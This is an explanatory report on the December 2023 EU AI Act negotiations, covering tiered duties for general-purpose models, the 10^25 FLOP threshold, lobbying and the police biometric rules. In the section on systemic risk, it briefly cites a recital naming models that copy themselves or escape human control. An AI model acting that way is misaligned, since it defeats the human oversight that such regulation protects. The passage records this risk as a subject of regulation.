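# The December 2023 EU AI Act trilogue: foundation models, biometric surveillance and who won

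## The law and the dispute before December 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Negotiators for the European Parliament, the Council of the EU (the member states' governments) and the European Commission (the EU's executive) agreed its political terms on 6 to 8 December 2023, in two sessions lasting about 37 hours in total. In the first session they agreed binding rules for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The heaviest duties fall on models that are among the most capable, and the law presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic performed. In the second session they settled how far police may use facial recognition and other AI that identifies people by bodily traits.

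A month before the December trilogue, a deal on foundation models looked unlikely. This was the term most people in the 2023 debate used for large models that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The Act calls them general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The dispute was over whether legal duties should fall on the companies that build such models or only on the companies that put them to a particular use.

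### The trilogue and the people in it

The Commission proposes EU laws. Parliament and the Council then each work out their own version, and both must adopt the same text before it becomes law. A trilogue is a closed-door meeting in which the three institutions look for that common text. The negotiators work from a document with four columns, three for the institutions' versions and one for the wording they agree on. Staff prepare drafts in technical meetings between the political ones. Outsiders see little of this, and the European Ombudsman has asked Parliament to consider publishing trilogue papers without waiting for requests.

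Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, negotiated for Parliament as its rapporteurs, the members who lead its work on a law. Spain, which held the Council's six-month rotating presidency in late 2023, negotiated for the governments. Its chief negotiator was Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. She could offer only what the other governments would support, and Coreper, the committee of their ambassadors, had to approve any change to the negotiating mandate. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, represented the Commission, which officially mediates in trilogues but also drafted its own compromises in this one.

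### Three texts that treated models differently

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by use. It banned a few practices, put strict requirements on "high-risk" uses such as hiring or policing, and asked for transparency in some other cases. It hardly covered model developers. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from shortly after the deal, recounts that the draft asked suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies building on them. The Commission had in mind models trained for a single task, and assumed that whoever built a high-risk product would get the necessary information from its suppliers. Critics saw this gap early. In a brief publicised by the Mozilla Foundation, a group of researchers argued that the draft effectively exempted the original developers of general-purpose AI, and that the law should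 cover such systems throughout their life cycle.

The Council moved slightly towards regulating general-purpose AI. Slovenia's presidency had wanted to leave it out of the law altogether, but in 2022 France's presidency added a separate title that applied some high-risk duties to it. Those duties applied only where the AI served a high-risk purpose, so the law would still regulate AI by use, which makes the French text easier to reconcile with France's position a year later. The governments kept this approach in the mandate they adopted on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), a later implementing act would specify how the requirements applied to general-purpose systems, after a consultation and an impact assessment. A developer could also avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

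Parliament, which was slower and so had time to react, adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. A new Article 28b would require developers of every foundation model, whatever its eventual use, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have to involve independent experts and document the risks they could not remove. For generative models, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary lists further duties: disclosing that content is AI-generated, building in safeguards against illegal content, and publishing detailed summaries of the copyrighted training data.

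### The tiered compromise and the walkout

Spain tried to reconcile the two mandates by proposing tiers with different duties. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement co-signed by the German developer Aleph Alpha, describes the plan as it stood on 24 October, the day of the fourth trilogue. All foundation models would have to be documented and tested. "Very capable" ones, identified by the compute used to train them, would also face red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by vetted outsiders. A third tier would cover general-purpose systems with very large numbers of business or private users.

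Competition was one argument for grading the duties. The economic think tank Bruegel warned in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* that Parliament's approach, which put the full set of duties on every developer, large or small, could entrench the market leaders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

After the trilogue of 24 October, *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) described the negotiators as having apparently reached a consensus on the approach. Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reported only progress, and gave 6 December as the date of what both sides hoped would be the last round. On 7 November Spain added a plan for supervision. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023),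 the Commission alone would investigate and enforce some of the duties on foundation models, and could demand access to a model to do so.

At a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, some governments objected to any regulation of foundation models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The next day, Parliament's staff met the Spanish presidency for a technical session on foundation models. They walked out together because, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), Spain no longer had a clear negotiating mandate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday, his estimate had returned to 50%.

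### What France, Germany and Italy proposed

On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a non-paper, an informal position document, and the press reported it the next day. The non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), accepts the Act as a whole but rejects both Parliament's duties and Spain's tiers. For foundation models, it proposes "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

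The mandatory part was the model card, a document that every developer would have to write and make available, describing how its model works, what it can do and where it fails. The governments' examples of its contents were the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. An AI governance body could draw up guidelines and check the cards, companies could report breaches to it, and it would publish suspected violations. No sanctions would apply at first. The EU could create a sanctions regime after an observation period if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules without correcting themselves, but it would first have to analyse the failures and carry out an impact assessment.

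The underlying argument was that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology, because the risk arises in the application. Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French developer Mistral AI, had made the same case in October. Quoted in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he compared models to a programming language, which people can use to write malware or ordinary software. In a statement of 16 November, reproduced by Willison (2023), he added that lawmakers ban malware but do not regulate the C language, even though people can write malware in it.

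The analogy is flawed because a model, unlike a programming language, can pick up biases from training data and has capabilities and faults that its developer put there, knowingly or not. The three governments partly conceded this by asking for model cards to include bias studies and red-teaming results, which test the model before anyone has chosen an application. The remaining dispute was over whether a developer that found a fault should have a legal duty to act on it.

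The governments also had a commercial concern that is not in the non-paper. The Decoder reported that they feared a code binding only the largest providers, most of them American, would make smaller European providers look less trustworthy and lose customers. This helps explain why they opposed the tiers, which appeared to favour small European firms.

### The case against exempting models

Opponents replied that exempting model developers would shift the duties to others. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, argued that the proposal moved compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of public agencies and small and medium-sized firms that adapt their models. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, made the same point about smaller businesses. These firms are badly placed to meet the duties, because a company that rents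 access to a model can test its own product and add filters but usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. If the fault lies in the data or the model, each customer can at best work around it separately.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, disputed the claim that lawmakers regulate finished products and never components such as models. It argued that models are themselves products, because companies such as OpenAI charge for access to them.

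Bareis went further and wrote that the plan amounted to lofty principles with no external check. The criticism was fair on sanctions but somewhat overstated, since the governance body could have checked model cards and named suspected offenders.

On 26 November the philosopher Luciano Floridi, Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, president of the science-policy organisation Atomium, and sixteen co-signatories, most of them academics, wrote to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz. In the letter, the AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), they objected that companies writing their own rules may put profit before safety and that nobody had settled who would monitor the codes. They also argued to industry that self-regulation rewards the firms that spend least on it and leaves all of them guessing whether a stricter law will follow. Two days later another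 group of experts warned the German government that a weakened or failed Act would be a "historic failure".

An unnamed Parliament official responded, "This is a declaration of war," according to the Euractiv article *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

### Who lobbied, and what the documents prove

Much of the evidence on lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, so its documents deserve more weight than its conclusions. In *Byte by byte*, published in the weeks after the walkout, it counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academia. (The group later put the corporate share for the year at 78 percent.) It also published position papers obtained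 through freedom-of-information requests to the Swedish government. Meta had sent member states a 134-page table that copied the negotiators' four-column format, with "Meta's suggestion" in the last column.

The large American companies disagreed about how to regulate foundation models. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) opposed the tiers and the compute threshold. The company pointed out that two models can use equal compute but differ greatly in safety if only one developer has cleaned its data and tested the result. Google preferred performance tests, like crash tests for cars, with voluntary codes setting the details. It admitted that such tests were not yet well established, which left lawmakers with little to write into a statute. In a paper of 13 October, Microsoft asked for rules on only the most capable models,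 which was much closer to Spain's top tier.

The evidence about the two European start-ups mainly concerns their access to policymakers. Mistral had 22 employees, and its chief lobbyist was Cédric O, previously France's secretary of state for digital affairs. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that the company met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after its founding and dined with Macron at the Élysée. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and it argued in its lobbying papers that the law should cover applications, not models. Yet in the statement of 24 October it accepted documentation and internal red-teaming for all foundation models, and external red-teaming and audits for closed ones. On paper, it had endorsed more binding duties than the German government would accept four weeks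 later.

The campaigners infer from all this that the start-ups "tipped the scales" and did Big Tech's work for it. It is plausible that the start-ups tipped the scales. Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust and also a guest at the Élysée, wrote afterwards of saying something one week and seeing the head of state announce a policy on it the next. But the similarity between Microsoft's position and the non-paper proves little about whether they did Big Tech's work. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 to regulate applications and not technology, and the non-paper reads much the same way, but so did the Commission's own 2021 draft and the Council's 2022 mandate. Berlin and Paris also had their own industrial policy aim, which was for Europe to have its own AI developers. The suspicion that Mistral acted as a front for Microsoft rests on Microsoft's €15 million investment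 in the company, which became public in February 2024, and on the impression of people close to the talks that Microsoft and Google had lobbied less towards the end. Green MEPs asked the Commission to look into it. The evidence justifies an inquiry but does not establish that Mistral acted for Microsoft.

### Why 6 December was the last date

France, Germany and Italy needed only one more member state to block the law in the Council. Passing it required a qualified majority of at least fifteen member states with 65 percent of the EU's population, and the three countries have nearly half of that population between them. Table.Media concluded on 21 November that no qualified majority for binding rules on foundation models was in sight.

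The Commission proposed a new draft that dropped the words "foundation model". According to Fortune (2023), it would have obliged the makers of particularly powerful general-purpose models to document them and accept official monitoring, which was much less than Parliament wanted. Agence Europe reported that a technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress on the issue. By 1 December, when the ambassadors were due to discuss it, the Commission and Spain both supported a two-tier scheme, Parliament insisted on requirements, and the three governments still favoured self-regulation, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models.

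All sides were under time pressure to reach a deal. "We look at the sixth of December as the last date," Tudorache said in mid-November. Spain's presidency ended on 31 December. Belgium would take over, but MEPs would start campaigning in the spring for the June 2024 European elections, and a new Commission would follow. Even a political agreement in December would leave months of technical drafting, which Artigas wanted to finish before the legislature ended, Eunews reported. If the talks failed, IAPP (2023) expected a delay of at least another year, with Hungary holding the Council presidency and a Parliament that might have a very different make-up. Benifei also wanted a quick deal because the United States, the United Kingdom and the G7 had all produced AI initiatives that autumn, and Parliament wanted to present its own model of regulation alongside them.

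Foundation models were one of several unresolved issues. Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places, while the governments wanted exceptions for the police. The two sides also had yet to agree how to divide enforcement between EU and national authorities. Tudorache said that these questions were linked and that the negotiators would have to solve them in parallel. Parliament's team had set aside the whole day for the talks and, if necessary, the whole night.

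## 6–7 December: the rules for foundation models and the 10^25 FLOP line

The first session ran from 3 pm on Wednesday 6 December 2023 until negotiators suspended it at 1 pm on Thursday, Agence Europe reported. In those 22 hours they agreed the rules for foundation models, the issue that had nearly caused the law to fail a month earlier, and left biometric surveillance for Friday. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) summarised the main terms on Thursday, based on Euractiv's account of a leaked text.

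Two drafts show how several terms changed in the final week. Spain sent the first to the governments' ambassadors on 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The second, the leaked *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dates from 6 December. Both have one tier for all GPAI models and another for those with systemic risk.

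| | Spain's draft, 28 November | Compromise, 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that puts a model in the upper tier | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | Enough by itself for the upper tier | One factor the Commission can weigh |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All GPAI models | Upper tier only |
| Duty to test the model adversarially | None | Upper tier |
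| Effect of following an approved code of practice | The law presumes compliance | A way to demonstrate compliance |
| How the Commission changes the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act |

Parliament gained on most of these points. Spain had told the governments that implementing acts would give them more say, but that it might have to concede some delegated acts, which Parliament can veto. Spain's draft had also let a company that ignored the code of practice rely on "self- or co-regulatory instruments", which was the draft's closest provision to the non-paper. That option had been dropped by 6 December. But Parliament lost a general duty to evaluate models, which Spain had been willing to offer.

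### What every provider must do

The lower-tier duties concern transparency. This was the easier part of the deal because Parliament, Spain and the three governments all accepted mandatory transparency in some form, as Stanford CRFM had noted on 1 December.

Every provider of a GPAI model must write technical documentation and keep it current. It covers the model's architecture and size, the origin of its training data, the compute and energy used, and test results. National authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can ask to see it. The provider must also give companies that build the model into their own products the information they need to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.

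Two further duties concern copyright. EU law allows companies to mine texts and images for data, but rightholders can opt out. A provider must have a policy for detecting and respecting these opt-outs, which applies wherever the training took place, according to the recitals (the law's explanatory passages). The provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of what it trained the model on. Under a recital that Parliament proposed, this summary should be broad rather than technical, listing the main databases and archives and describing the other sources in words.

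Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, welcomed the deal but thought these minimum standards far too weak. His *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) called for cybersecurity, red-teaming and measures against illegal output for every foundation model. None of the lower-tier duties requires a developer that finds a dangerous fault in its model to do more than document it.

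### What the upper tier adds

That obligation exists only in the upper tier. The provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods and test it adversarially. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The December text also required the provider to track and report energy consumption.

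The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread through the many products built on them. The recital in the December text gives examples: help with making chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or escape human control, discrimination and disinformation.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that the definition is somewhat circular. A model is in the upper tier because of its capabilities, and only risks specific to those capabilities count. But most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller models. On a strict reading, a provider could argue that bias or disinformation is not specific to its model and so falls outside the duty. The recital's examples include both, however, which makes this reading hard to defend.

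Parliament had wanted developers to involve independent experts, and Spain's October plan would have required vetted outsiders to do the red-teaming. The compromise lets providers do the testing internally. Hacker thought outsiders would make the testing less biased.

### The open-source exemption

A developer can avoid both sets of documentation by releasing its model under a free and open-source licence and publishing the weights (the numerical values the model learns in training), the architecture and information on how to use it. The developer must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary. The exemption does not apply to models in the upper tier.

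The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the reasoning. Open release makes a model transparent in most respects, but it reveals little about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. The guidelines, which are not binding but which the Commission uses as the basis for enforcement, also interpret "open" narrowly. A model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users, or if the developer offers it only on its own paid or advertising-funded platform. Many models loosely called open must therefore meet all the lower-tier duties.

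Hacker considered the exemption too generous, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. He wanted minimum standards for open models from 10^24 FLOP, and even a ban on the open release of strong models at around 10^23. The worry about safeguards is reasonable, but open models are exempt only from paperwork, and requiring it would not stop anyone from removing a safeguard. A ban on open release might, but it would be very restrictive, because 10^23 is where the Commission now starts to regard a model as general-purpose.

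### How a voluntary code serves binding duties

France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct instead of legal duties. The compromise imposes legal duties on every provider, whether or not it signs the code of practice that describes how to fulfil them.

A law can require a company to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks without specifying which tests to run or when a result is bad enough to delay a release. The code of practice fills in these details. The AI Office organises the drafting and can invite model providers and national authorities to take part, with civil society in a supporting role. Providers can follow the finished code to show that they comply with the Act, or else must show it in some other adequate way.

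Signing the code has practical advantages. Under the guidelines, the European Commission mainly checks whether signatories keep to the code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Other providers should explain their approach, for example by comparing it with the code point by point, and may face more requests for information and access to their models. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which only a harmonised European standard can do. The code is a stopgap until such standards exist. If no adequate code is ready in time, the Commission can impose common rules itself, which gives companies a reason to help draft the code.

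Carey (2025) objects in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act leaves private companies to decide much of what systemic risk means in practice. The companies do have a large role, but the AI Office and a board of member states' representatives must judge whether the code of practice is adequate. The codes proposed in the non-paper would not have had this check.

### How a model gets into the upper tier

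Articles 51 and 52 of the Act contain the classification rules, and Annex XIII lists the criteria for individual decisions. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model passes the test if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will cross it. Companies plan their compute in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate it before the main training run starts, which means they may have to notify the Commission before the model has been trained.

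With the notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the leading models. It cannot rely on safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them still carries the risk. The upper-tier duties apply while the Commission decides. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces this right of rebuttal to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

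The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, the quality of its data, its autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of its users. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

The Commission can change the threshold or add other indicators by delegated act, without reopening the law. The December text only empowered it to make such changes, but under the final Article 51 it "shall" do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

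### Working out the compute

A common approximation for the compute needed to train a language model is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable values, and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve the prediction.

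A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just under two-thirds of the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

These figures cover only the main training run. The Act also counts compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. The 70-billion-parameter model could still reach the upper tier if its developer used another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it before release.

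The threshold is a total amount of computation, so it does not matter how quickly a developer reaches it. Some reports in 2023 mistook it for a speed. Agence Europe called it "10 yottaflops" and described it as a measure of computing speed, and a footnote in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* defined FLOPs as operations per second. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.5 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. A developer could reach that total in about two weeks with 10,000 chips or twenty weeks with 1,000.

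### Why 10^25?

The origin of the 10^25 threshold is only partly known. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the negotiators discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26. A prominent paper on frontier AI had used 10^26 as an example in July 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI used it that autumn for reporting to the US government. Spain's November draft also used 10^26.

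Neither draft explains why the line then dropped to a tenth of that. A plausible reason is that 10^26 would have left the upper tier empty. Hacker knew of only one model definitely above 10^25, GPT-4, but thought Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others might be too. The Commission's remarks to journalists after the deal fit this explanation. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, drawing on TechCrunch's coverage of the briefing, reports that officials had chosen the criterion to include important generative models. The officials would not say which ones and left companies to assess their own models.

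Hacker argued that the line should have been 10^24, which would have added GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, models he thought already posed systemic risks. To answer the objection about cost, he cited a think tank's study. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. For models around 10^24, Hacker put the figure at roughly 1 percent, which he thought Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford.

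The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules, so its figures are not neutral, but it estimated the cost of Parliament's Article 28b, the most demanding set of duties under negotiation. If the estimate is roughly right, cost was a weak reason for sparing models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

Clark, by contrast, predicted a few months after the deal that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it anticipated. He estimated that a 10^25 FLOP training run cost about $7 million, or $10 million allowing for mishaps, compared with about $100 million for 10^26. Many companies could spend $10 million, and he guessed that Mistral's latest large model was already above the line.

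### The threshold since 2023

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines added a second, lower figure to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Act does not say how large such a model must be, although a recital mentions a billion parameters. The Commission now uses 10^23 FLOP as an indicator, provided that the model can generate text, speech, images or video. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the draft had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because universities and non-profits had built the smaller models among its examples purely for research. The indicator is not decisive, since a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP.

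The upper threshold has been more contentious. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and the Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, while tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

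The AI omnibus, the regulation that amended the Act in 2026, did not change the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives that figure.

Whether a higher threshold would work better depends on how closely compute tracks capability, and that relationship is weakening. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that rate held for the three years after the trilogue, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 6³, or 216. A developer could then match a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 with about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the compute at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose.

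This is a problem if the aim is to catch dangerous capabilities, because a model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous after better models appear. It is less of a problem under the Act's own definition, which covers only models that match the most advanced ones, a standard that rises over time. By that definition, the main fault of a fixed line is that it covers too many models. Companies with ageing or mediocre models above 10^25 FLOP have to notify the Commission and argue for an exemption case by case.

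Raising the line tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would spare them, but it could also leave out models that the upper tier is meant to cover. As algorithms become more efficient, a developer may be able to build one of the most advanced models with less compute than that. The Commission would then have to designate the model individually or rely on the developer to classify it.

The alternative is to measure capabilities directly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) advises regulators to use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer evaluation, to update the threshold, and to combine it with other measures. The Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends reserving the most expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields. It also says that accurate classification needs robust, standardised safety benchmarks, and that policymakers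 should encourage their development. The Act allows the Commission to add benchmarks by delegated act, but until it does, the 10^25 FLOP threshold agreed in December 2023 is the only general trigger for the upper tier.

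## 8 December: facial recognition and police use of AI

Towards the end of the first session, the negotiators turned from foundation models to police use of AI and could not agree. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023) quotes one participant as telling Reuters, "We need to sleep so we can reassess the texts." The negotiators stopped on Thursday afternoon and resumed at 9 am on Friday.

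By then the Council had proposed a package. Baccini (2023) reported in *22 hours not enough* that Parliament's negotiators were under pressure to accept the Council's position almost in full. In *AI Act drama*, a press release issued that day, AlgorithmWatch also objected to the working conditions. It argued that after an afternoon, a night and a morning of talks, nobody in the room was fit to decide on laws meant to protect people.

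### Two mandates on biometrics

The main dispute was over remote biometric identification (RBI), which means identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits. Real-time RBI checks live footage against a list of wanted people, while post RBI searches recordings.

Parliament had voted in June 2023 for a full ban on real-time RBI in public spaces, and wanted a judge to authorise any post RBI. According to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*, it also voted to ban predictive policing (software that estimates who will commit crimes), the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV, and biometric categorisation, which sorts people by traits such as race or religion. Access Now's *What’s not in the EU AI Act deal* reports that Parliament's ban on emotion recognition covered work, education, policing and migration.

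The two rapporteurs had moved away from this mandate before December. Digital Watch's *Leading MEPs push back on EU AI rulebook’s law enforcement section* describes a compromise paper in which Benifei and Tudorache offered exceptions, such as targeted searches for victims of certain crimes. Most MEPs still opposed giving the police more leeway to use AI.

The governments' 2022 mandate let police use remote biometric identification (RBI) in public where strictly necessary. Shortly before the trilogue, Spain suggested that the governments accept several of Parliament's bans, covering face scraping, emotion recognition at work and in education, categorisation by sensitive traits, and predictive policing of individuals. A newsletter reposted as apDC's *AI Act’s COREPER mandates, CRA final agreement* (2023) reports that the ambassadors were flexible on procedural matters such as impact assessments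 but much less willing to concede on the bans or on national security, which left Spain with little to offer Parliament.

### The Council's "final deal"

The German news site netzpolitik.org published the package, a document headed "Prohibitions – final deal". Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* found most of it close to the Council's original position but some of it surprising, especially the part on categorisation. The package would have let police sort people by race, political opinion, union membership, religion or sexual orientation if the trait was directly linked to a specific crime or threat. A drafting note gave religiously and politically motivated crimes as examples.

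The package banned emotion recognition only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It classed remote biometric identification from recorded footage (post RBI) as high-risk. Police would have had to notify two supervisory authorities when they used it, but would not have needed a judge's permission to search.

Real-time RBI would have been legal for three purposes: finding victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and locating or identifying people in criminal cases. The third purpose would have covered only 19 types of crime, from terrorism to trafficking in cultural goods, and only offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge would have had to authorise each use, though in an emergency police could have started first and requested authorisation within 48 hours.

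The package did include one check that the adopted Article 5 lacks. It would have given the Commission "systemic oversight and control" of real-time RBI, including the power to open inquiries on its own initiative. Under the adopted article, the Commission only collects and publishes annual reports.

### How Parliament split

Our knowledge of Parliament's reaction comes from reporters, mainly at Euractiv, whose account Henning relays. Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez, the Spanish leader of Parliament's social democrats, reportedly supported the Council's demands, at least for a time. García Pérez's party was in power in Madrid and, in Henning's view, obviously wanted to present a successful compromise. Benifei, also a social democrat, opposed the demands. The negotiating team eventually agreed on a counter-proposal with more bans.

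Even Benifei accepted there would be exceptions. Just before the talks began, he told an Eunews event that Parliament had to balance some concessions to the governments with independent supervision, "so that the state does not control itself". The disagreement within Parliament therefore seems to have been about how much to concede and on what conditions.

On Friday the two sides examined proposals in separate rooms, with technical meetings in between. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, written that evening before the outcome was known, reported that the Council might give way on some bans, but as little as possible on those affecting security. The negotiators reached agreement shortly before midnight.

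### What the law allows

Article 5 of the adopted Act contains the bans, and Article 26(10) contains the conditions for post RBI.

| | Parliament's mandate | Council's package | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time RBI in public | Full ban | Police use for three purposes; 19 types of crime | Police use for three similar purposes; 16 types of crime |
| Post RBI | Judicial authorisation | High-risk; notification only | High-risk; authorisation, except to identify a suspect for the first time |
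| Categorisation by sensitive traits | Ban | Ban, unless the trait has a direct link to a crime or threat | Ban, with an unclear exception for law enforcement |
| Emotion recognition | Ban at work, in education, policing and migration | Ban at work and in education | Ban at work and in education |
| Predictive policing | Ban | No investigation of a person based solely on a prediction | No prediction based solely on profiling or personality |
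| Untargeted face scraping | Ban | Ban | Ban |

Parliament lost its full ban on real-time RBI, but the conditions are stricter than in the package. Police have 24 hours to seek authorisation in an emergency instead of 48, and they can no longer postpone the fundamental rights impact assessment. The list of crimes no longer includes computer crime, arson or trafficking in cultural goods. However, an independent administrative authority can now authorise a search in place of a judge.

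The ban on predictive policing is also wider than the one in the package, because it covers the prediction as well as the decision to investigate. It still applies only to predictions about individuals, so software that predicts where crimes will happen remains legal.

The adopted ban on biometric categorisation, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not cover "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", although early reports suggested that Parliament had got its way on the issue. The phrase follows an exception for labelling and filtering lawfully acquired datasets, and it is unclear whether it exempts anything more. If it does, police would have more freedom than under the Council's package, which required a link to a specific crime.

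### An example: looking for a robber

Suppose that an armed man robs a jeweller's and a shop camera records his face. The police want the cameras at the main station to alert them if he walks past. This is real-time RBI, and Article 5 imposes several conditions:

1. The member state must have a law that allows real-time RBI for this purpose and this offence. Without one, the ban applies.
2. The offence must be on the list in Annex II, which INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes robbery only if it is organised or armed, so the police could not use live cameras to find a lone, unarmed robber.
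3. The police must have completed a fundamental rights impact assessment and registered the system in an EU database. In an emergency they can register it later.
4. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise the search and limit it to the period, places and people strictly necessary. If the police started without permission and the authority then refuses it, they must stop at once and delete all the data.
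5. The police must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use.

If the system flags a passer-by, the police cannot take a decision that harms the person legally on the strength of the match alone.

Recorded footage is much easier to use. The police can compare the robber's face with a database of photographs without authorisation, because Article 26(10) exempts the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if it rests on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Once they have a name and want to search a month of station recordings for him, they need authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. It can come from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. Unlike Article 5, Article 26(10) does not explicitly require this authority to be independent.

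The rules for searching recordings contain no list of crimes and no minimum sentence, so the same rules would apply to a search for a shoplifter. Police must still link each search to a specific offence, note it in the case file and report on their use of the system every year. The Act counts short delays as real time, so police cannot avoid the rules for live searches by waiting a few minutes.

### The national-security exemption

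None of these conditions applies to AI that a state uses exclusively for national security. France led the governments that asked for a broad exemption, according to IAPP. The package did not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body they entrusted with the work, and it excluded systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. Article 2(3) as adopted also excludes systems used exclusively for national security.

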